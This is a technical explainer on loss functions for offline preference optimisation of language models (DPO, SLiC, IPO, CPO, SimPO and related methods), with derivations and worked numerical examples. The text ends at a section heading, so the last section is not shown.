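# Loss functions for offline preference optimisation and their gradients

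## Preference pairs, reward models and the margin

Offline preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a human or another model preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), dates from 2023, and researchers have since proposed many alternative loss functions. A loss function turns the model's current behaviour on a pair into a number that training tries to reduce. The loss's gradient determines how strongly each pair affects the model's weights, and much of the difference between the methods lies in the strength of this effect. The methods use mostly the same inputs, which are the log-probability of each response, usually under two models, and sometimes a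 score for each response.

### The log-probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these numbers, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, so its logarithm is a sum:

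$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, called the policy, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the response tokens before position $t$. The sum covers only the response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) specifies that this includes the end-of-response marker but excludes the prompt and any padding.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A response of 300 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of about −153, which is a probability of roughly $10^{-67}$. This value is useless on its own for most purposes, so the losses use differences between log-probabilities. Small changes per token also add up. If training makes each of the 300 tokens 1% more likely, the log-probability of the response rises by about 3, and the response becomes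 about twenty times as likely.

### What the dataset holds, and what "offline" rules out

A preference dataset is a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the recipe from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the model to be trained generates both responses, and humans pick the better one. Recent recipes often take both from other models. For the Swiss open model Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) generated responses with 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. A large Qwen model then scored each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team averaged the four scores and paired the best response to each prompt with the worst, which gave 245,898 pairs.

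The Allen Institute for AI built preference pairs for the reasoning version of its Olmo 3 model without scoring the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes taking every chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the grounds that the larger model is better overall. Such a dataset gives the order of each pair but not the size of the gap between the two responses, so a loss that needs the gap can't use it until someone scores them.

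"Offline" means that the policy generates no new responses during training. The data may have started as the policy's own samples, but it stays fixed while the policy changes with each weight update. If the policy drifts towards a bad response that isn't in the dataset, no pair will directly penalise it. In exchange, training takes fewer resources. The comparison model is frozen, so its log-probabilities can be cached, which cuts peak memory by about half according to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training. In an online method, the policy keeps generating responses as it changes. For example, the online stage for Apertus 1.5 samples eight or twelve responses per prompt, has a judge model score them, and trains on the best and the worst.

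Several recent open models still have an offline stage. Olmo 3 puts DPO between supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. *Jais 2* (2026) reports using DPO on over 200,000 pairs, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports using it on Olmo 3's preference data. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an anchored variant of DPO, and *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) a mix of DPO with a classification loss. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 was trained with offline and then online DPO, while the 8-billion-parameter version was trained only with online DPO. Other recent models rely less on the offline stage. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that online DPO aligned its models significantly better than the offline variant, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) relies mainly on reinforcement learning against a reward model for alignment. Lambert judges that DPO leads to a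 solid model but not to the best one.

### From comparisons to rewards

A label gives the winner of a comparison and leaves out by how much it won. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the missing link. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a response winning depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma(\Delta r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

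The reward gap $\Delta r$ is $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring $y_w$, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Beyond that the chance increases very little, reaching 99.8% at a gap of 6.

Under this model, some labels will favour the worse response even if every annotator is careful. If the true gap between two responses is 1, the worse one wins 27% of comparisons. The dataset then lists it as "chosen", and the gap between chosen and rejected is −1. A single label per pair isn't enough to tell whether the chosen response is actually better.

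Rewards also have no absolute level. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so a reward of 2 can mean different things on different prompts. Differences in reward are measured in log-odds of winning, but differences in scores from other sources may not be. For example, a one-point lead on a judge's one-to-five scale may not correspond to a 73% win rate. It is safer to read score gaps as log-odds when they come from fitted preference models. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites a 2022 result that the accuracy of such models, at $10^8$ to $10^{10}$ parameters, roughly follows the logistic curve of the predicted gap.

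### The two-stage route

Before DPO, the usual way to train a model on comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token towards a given answer, whereas RLHF rates whole responses and can also push the model away from bad ones (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF has two stages, which follow an initial round of supervised fine-tuning.

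The first stage fits a reward model $r_\phi$. As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, this is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average over the dataset of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. A pair that the reward model scores equally costs 0.69. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 3, the cost drops to 0.05, and if it puts the chosen response behind by 3, the cost is 3.05.

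In the second stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the checkpoint from which this stage of training starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses generated by the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was fitted, and without the penalty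 the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Keeping the reference policy gives an expected reward of 0.5 and no KL penalty. Always answering A gives a reward of 1 but has a KL divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the reference. At $\beta = 1$, subtracting the KL penalty leaves 0.31, which is worse than keeping the reference policy. The best policy at this $\beta$ answers A 73% of the time and scores 0.62. At $\beta = 0.1$, always answering A scores 0.93 and is very nearly optimal.

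The second stage is hard to optimise directly because gradients cannot pass from the reward back through sampled text, which consists of discrete tokens. The standard approach was PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs fresh samples throughout training. Offline losses avoid this sampling. DPO also drops the separate reward model and fits the policy to the labels in one step, while some later losses keep a reward model but use it only to score the pairs in the dataset.

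### The margin

To train on a fixed pair without sampling, an offline loss needs some measure of how far the policy has moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. That measure is the margin:

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The scaled margin $u = \beta\rho$ is the difference between two terms of the form $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, one for each response in the pair. Rafailov and colleagues call this term the implicit reward. It is the reward implied by the policy's probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. So $u$ is the policy's counterpart to the reward gap $\Delta r$, and $\sigma(u)$ is the corresponding preference probability.

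Take a pair with the following log-probabilities, and let $\beta$ be 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −120 | −100 |
| Policy after some training | −118 | −108 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +2 | −8 |

The margin is $2 - (-8) = 10$ and the scaled margin is 1, so the policy implies a 73% chance that the chosen response wins. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the margin was 0 and the implied chance was 50%.

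The margin measures change relative to the reference, so it can be positive while the rejected response is still more likely under the policy. In the table, the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. The policy reduces that gap to 10, which still makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely. The margin can also rise while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the log-probabilities had ended at −125 for the chosen response and −115 for the rejected one, the margin would also be 10, although both responses would have lost probability. Lambert warns of this risk, called likelihood displacement, and points to a DPO run on a small Olmo model where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen response drifted down.

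The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on how a recipe treats length. In the plain version above, log-ratios are sums over tokens, so long responses can build up large margins from small changes per token. Some recent recipes, including those in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026), divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens. This shrinks the margin by a factor of several hundred, so $\beta$ has to grow to match. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* converts a plain $\beta$ of 0.05 by multiplying it by a typical response length of 364.5 tokens, which gives 18.2. Xu and colleagues used $\beta = 25$ for the length-normalised offline stage of Apertus 1.5 and $\beta = 0.1$ for the online stage. These values are similar in strictness for responses of 300 tokens, where a normalised 25 corresponds to a plain value of about 0.08.

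### Three senses of "close"

When we ask what a loss does with close pairs, "close" can mean at least three things.

- **A small reward gap.** The two responses are about equally good according to the reward model or rater. Training doesn't change this.
- **A small current margin.** The policy has barely shifted the odds between the two responses relative to the reference. This changes at every step. When training starts from the reference policy, all pairs have a margin of exactly 0, whether they are near-ties or blowouts.
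- **Similar text or representation.** The responses share most of their wording, or the model's internal activations for them are nearly the same.

The textual difference between two responses, the gap between their rewards and the margin do not determine one another. A correct arithmetic solution and a copy with one wrong digit in the answer are almost identical as text, yet their rewards may be far apart. Two competent poems on different subjects can have equal rewards but share few words. Training can also produce a large margin for a pair with nearly equal rewards, because the DPO loss falls whenever the margin grows and contains no term for the size of the reward gap.

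In practice, the reward gap and the margin seem to differ considerably. *Less is More* (2025) compared the gaps from an external reward model with the implicit reward differences of DPO-trained policies and found a weak correlation. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) made a similar comparison for three DPO variants of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation between the implicit reward difference and the score difference in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, was between 0.29 and 0.35. Even a variant that had access to the true score differences during training reached only about 0.34.

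Papers use "reward margin" for both the gap that a reward model predicts and the difference between implicit rewards. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* even uses the letter $\rho$ for both, in that order. A claim that low-margin pairs are harmful, or especially informative, can therefore be about near-ties in quality or about pairs that the policy has yet to learn.

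## From a reward model to a policy loss: DPO and its classification relatives

In two-stage RLHF, a reward model scores responses and a separate training run optimises the policy against those scores. DPO replaces that search with the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which exists for any known reward function. Rearranging this solution expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so a loss written for a reward model becomes a loss for the policy itself.

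### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. Maximising the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The whole expression would now be a KL divergence if this denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't generally sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, fixes that:

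$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work and derive it in an appendix.

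Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Reward | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.793$. The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference policy to 1.35, with a KL divergence of 0.32, which leaves 1.03 after the penalty. Always giving the third response would give a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy moves further from the reference policy, to about (0.04, 0.16, 0.80).

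A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 1.03 here. The second response's reward of 1 is above the average under the reference policy but below this threshold, so its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.292.

### Reading the formula backwards

For a language model, nobody can compute $Z$ exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1500}$ strings of 300 tokens, and the sum runs over all strings of every length. DPO gets around this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

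$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. This leaves $\Delta r = \beta\rho$, where $\rho$ is the margin at the optimal policy. In the table, the third and first responses have log-ratios of 0.973 and −1.027. The difference between these log-ratios is 2, which equals the difference between the two rewards.

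Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(\Delta r)$, so it is also $\sigma(\beta\rho)$ for the optimal policy. DPO treats that policy as the unknown and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the scaled margin $u = \beta\rho$ in place of the reward difference. Computing it for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models.

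Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards in this form doesn't restrict which ones DPO can learn, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that the policy can be any distribution. Each reward function then corresponds to exactly one policy, and reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt share the same policy. In the example, writing the rewards (0, 1, 2) in terms of the policy gives (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973), which has the same gaps. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses because the constant also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by picking the best response, then the best of those left, and so on.

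### Other losses from binary classification

The inversion doesn't depend on the logistic loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat reward modelling as binary classification, where the task is to predict which of two responses won and the reward difference is the prediction. Statisticians have studied many losses for this task. The recipe, which they call GPO, takes any such loss $f$ and applies it to $\beta\rho$ instead of to the reward difference:

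$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big].$$

Their table lists six losses. The last three columns below give the loss on a pair the policy gets badly wrong ($u=-3$), one it hasn't moved ($u=0$) and one it gets clearly right ($u=3$).

| Classification loss | Preference method | $f(u)$ | $u=-3$ | $u=0$ | $u=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
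| Hinge | SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-u)$ | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Exponential | none at the time | $e^{-u}$ | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Truncated quadratic | none at the time | $\max(0,\,1-u)^2$ | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Savage | none at the time | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

Only the squared loss penalises a pair for being ranked correctly by too wide a margin. IPO also has its own derivation, which doesn't start from classification. The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, a 1990s method for combining weak classifiers, and gives a badly misranked pair an extremely large loss. The Savage loss, $(1-\sigma(u))^2$, is the squared distance between the policy's implied win probability and 1, so no pair's loss can exceed 1. This bound helps when some labels are wrong.

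Tang and colleagues describe the family as convex and require the loss to slope downwards at $u=0$, so that training starts by raising the margin. The Savage loss meets the slope condition but isn't convex, because it is concave for $u$ below −0.69.

The optimal margin also differs between these losses. Suppose annotators compare the same two responses many times and the better one wins a fraction $p$ of the comparisons. The average loss is $p f(u) + (1-p) f(-u)$, and minimising it over $u$ gives the following.

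| Loss | Best $u$ | Reward gap of 1 ($p = 0.73$) | Reward gap of 3 ($p = 0.95$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1 | 3 |
| Exponential | $\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | $2p-1$ | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Hinge | 1 if $p>\frac12$ | 1 | 1 |

All six losses give the better response a positive margin, but only the logistic and Savage losses recover the Bradley-Terry reward gap. The exponential loss halves the gap, the two quadratic losses compress it to below 1, and the hinge loss keeps only the order. A policy trained to the optimum of the hinge loss would therefore give the same margin to a slightly better response as to a much better one.

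### The original SLiC loss

The hinge row above is a tidied version of the method it names. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, published their loss in the same month as DPO, and it has no reference policy inside the hinge:

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta - \log\pi(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi(y_{\mathrm{target}}\mid x).$$

The first term compares raw log-probabilities and is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by at least $\delta$, which they set to 1. The second is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on a target response, and is meant to keep the model near its starting point without a second copy of the weights. Winata and colleagues note that $\delta$ can also vary with the difference in score or rank, so that the loss uses information about the size of the reward gap.

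Using raw log-probabilities changes how far the policy must move on each pair. In the pair from the previous section, the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. With $\delta = 1$, the SLiC loss on this pair starts at 21, and the policy has to close the whole gap of 20 and add a margin of 1 before the loss reaches zero. With $\beta = 1$, the GPO version starts at 1 and reaches zero once the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 1 relative to the rejected one's. If the starting model already gives the chosen response a log-probability more than 1 higher than the rejected one's, the SLiC hinge starts at zero and provides no gradient, while the GPO hinge still does.

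Zhao and colleagues tested the loss on summaries of Reddit posts with T5 models, an older family of Google language models. After supervised fine-tuning, a 770-million-parameter model beat the human-written reference summaries in 45% of comparisons, as judged by a separate ranking model. Training directly on a fixed set of 64,000 human preferences over other models' summaries raised this to 83%. Training instead on ranked summaries from the fine-tuned model itself gave 86%. The direct version was less stable, and its summaries kept getting longer during training, so the 83% depends on picking a good checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the other models' summaries differed too much from what their own model would write. The models are small by current standards, but the mismatch between the data and the policy matters for every offline loss.

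### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

Tang and colleagues justify the recipe by proving that a policy that globally minimises $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]$ is also the optimal KL-penalised policy for a reward function that globally minimises $\mathbb{E}[f(\Delta r)]$. The proof is a change of variables. Each reward function has its own optimal policy, and the reward function and that policy give the same value of the loss, so a minimiser of one expectation gives a minimiser of the other.

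The reward function in the theorem is whichever one minimises $f$, so different losses can lead to different policies. With enough Bradley-Terry labels, minimising the logistic loss recovers the true reward gaps. Minimising the hinge loss gives a reward function with every gap flattened, and the resulting policy is optimal for those flattened rewards.

The loss may also have no minimiser. Most preference datasets label each pair once. If no response appears in two pairs, a reward model free to score each response separately can always lower the logistic loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores in every pair, so the loss approaches zero without reaching it. The trained policy then depends on when training stops and on the optimiser's path.

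In an early experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a classifier to score the results. Across 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true scores. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, so the difference must have come from how well each method approached it, at least with the small models and PPO implementations of 2023.

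The data must also cover the responses. In the three-response example, suppose that annotators compare only the first and third responses. Matching their reward gap of 2 fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but leaves the second response's probability unconstrained. A policy of roughly (0.025, 0.900, 0.075) therefore has the same DPO loss as the optimal policy, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), but its value under the KL-penalised objective is 0.21 instead of 1.03. Two-stage RLHF would penalise this policy for its KL divergence, because it samples from the policy and would often draw the second response.

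For similar reasons, Rafailov and colleagues recommend a reference policy that resembles the source of the data. If the model that wrote the responses isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference.

### When the policy class is too small

So far we have let the policy be any distribution over responses. A language model has billions of weights, but it has to assign probabilities to far more combinations of prompt and response. A weight change that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. If no setting of the weights produces $\pi^*$, the estimation problem is misspecified, and the equivalence with RLHF no longer follows.

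*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that in that case DPO picks the policy whose implied win probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by a KL divergence for each pair and weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. These weights determine which pairs the policy gets right, unless some policy can match every win probability, in which case they have no effect.

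The example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single weight $\theta$. The model's probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise A's probability without lowering B's. Training starts from $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. The proof assumes a large $\beta$ and a dataset dominated by comparisons of A with C. The same result holds at $\beta = 1$ if 98% of the comparisons are between A and C and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%, even with unlimited data.

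| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, one weight | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards, one weight | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |
| Best policy of any kind | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.58 |

In most of DPO's training comparisons, A beats C, so DPO raises $\theta$ to 0.91. That nearly matches A's win rate over C, but it lowers the probability of B, the best response, and leaves the model worse than before training. RLHF with the same one-weight model moves $\theta$ the opposite way, to about −1, because it optimises the reward over all the responses the model could produce. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would also move $\theta$ in the right direction, to about −0.43. The reference policy is uniform, so the failure doesn't come from responses that it rarely produces.

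Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds a free offset to the implicit reward of each training response inside the loss. The offsets represent the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty keeps them from capturing anything that should have changed the policy. In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO scoring 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. Correcting misspecification may not explain the whole gain, though, since the offsets could also compensate for mislabelled pairs.

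In two-stage RLHF, the reward model class can also be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the best policies that RLHF and DPO could reach with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class lacks $\pi^*$, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. Running DPO online doesn't always close that gap. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$ but the reward model is too weak, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. This case is plausible, and Shi and colleagues point to a well-known 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. When both are too small, either method can do better.

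With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even when both classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of roughly $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the numerators are 1,000 and about 69, ignoring constants. Because the task is constructed, the result is little evidence of how sparse real preferences are.

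Changing the classification loss doesn't remove misspecification. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) considers methods that don't assume a particular link between rewards and win rates. Even with these methods, training converges on the policy that best fits the preferences, which may not be the one closest to $\pi^*$. Guaranteeing that the two are close requires an extra condition, roughly that the loss increases in proportion to the policy's distance from $\pi^*$.

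### Dropping the reference policy

The reference policy can keep the model from preferring the chosen response even when nothing is misspecified. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

For the pair whose chosen and rejected responses have reference log-probabilities of −120 and −100, a reward gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one from −20 to −10. The rejected response is still more likely, and the chosen response becomes more likely only when the reward gap exceeds 2.

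Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from such cases that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever $\pi^*$ ranks a rejected response higher. This seems too strong, because by their own equations the RLHF optimum has these same log-odds, as does the policy DPO finds when it matches the true win rates. The problem they describe is real, but it comes from the KL penalty that both methods share. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a constraint that favours the chosen response in absolute terms.

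A blunter remedy is to leave the reference policy out. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which Haoran Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024 for machine translation, does this and adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big) - \log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

The first term is DPO with a reference policy that gives every response the same probability, since equal reference probabilities cancel. Its optimum is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ alone. In the three-response example, that would be (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) instead of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). This is harmless for three sensible responses, but a uniform reference for a language model would put nearly all its probability on random strings of tokens, so staying close to it does nothing to keep the text fluent. The fine-tuning term has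 to do that, as in SLiC.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen also introduced in 2024, drops the reference policy and averages the log-probability over the tokens of each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the fixed margin by which the chosen response must outscore the rejected one before the policy counts as favouring it. Beyond that margin, the gradient still widens the gap, but more weakly.

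These changes affect a pair's loss from the first step. Suppose the chosen response in the running example has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. Under DPO, the pair starts at $u = 0$ with a loss of 0.69, like every other pair. The first term of CPO, at $\beta = 0.1$, starts from −2 with a loss of 2.13, because the chosen response is less likely in total. The chosen response is more likely per token, at −0.40 against −0.50, so SimPO already ranks the pair correctly. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the SimPO loss is still 1.17, about twice the 0.60 it would be without the required margin $\gamma$.

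Averaging over length also breaks the derivation of DPO, whether or not the loss keeps a reference policy. The term $\beta\log Z$ cancels only because it is the same for both responses. Dividing each response's reward by its length leaves a remainder of

$$\beta\log Z(x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right),$$

which is zero for every prompt only if the two responses are equally long. The length-normalised DPO stage of Apertus 1.5 therefore isn't an exact route to the KL-penalised optimum either. What averaging offers in return is control over length, because long responses can no longer build up large margins from small changes per token.

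## Losses with a fixed target margin: IPO and softened labels

A loss with a target margin reaches its minimum at a finite margin, where its gradient on the pair is zero, whereas the DPO loss has no minimum on a pair labelled only once. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gets such a target by changing the objective from which DPO is derived. Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss but assumes that each label has a small chance of being wrong.

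### An objective without rewards

RLHF infers rewards from preferences and then maximises them. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, skip the reward and work with $p(y \succ y')$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

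The objective compares the policy's response $y$ with a response $y'$ from $\mu$, the fixed source of the dataset's responses. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and the framework is called ΨPO. The coefficient $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$ but is written differently because the two aren't on the same scale when $\Psi$ isn't a reward.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the logit $\Psi(q) = \log[q/(1-q)]$ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. The model sets $p(y\succ y') = \sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, and the logit is the inverse of $\sigma$, so $\Psi(p(y\succ y')) = r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over $y'\sim\mu$ gives $r(y)$ minus the mean reward under $\mu$. That mean is the same for every $y$, so it doesn't affect the optimal policy.

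The logit rises steeply as a win probability approaches 100%. Raising the probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the objective, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100% the logit is infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of $\tau$. Small samples can produce an estimate of 100% even when the true preference is weaker. If one response would win 80% of comparisons, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single annotator always gives an estimate of 0 or 1.

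Two-stage RLHF has the same optimum as DPO but is less prone to overfitting in practice. A regularised reward model keeps the reward gap finite, and Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

IPO uses the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$. The quantity to maximise is then $p(y\succ\mu)$, the average win rate of $y$ against responses from $\mu$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary RLHF with this win rate as the reward, taking $\mu$ to be the reference policy. The usual formula for the optimal policy gives the margin between any two responses:

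$$\rho^*(y,y') = \frac{p(y\succ\mu) - p(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}.$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed $1/\tau$, and $\tau$ limits the policy even when every preference is certain.

The drawback is that the optimum now depends on which responses $\mu$ produces as opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this dependence to compare sampling strategies. Take three responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If $\mu$ produces the worst one 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the middle response's win rate exceeds the worst one's by 0.22, and the best one's exceeds the middle one's by 0.17. If $\mu$ instead produces the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the two differences swap. The DPO optimum would be the same in both cases, provided that the policy can represent it.

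### From win rates to a loss on pairs

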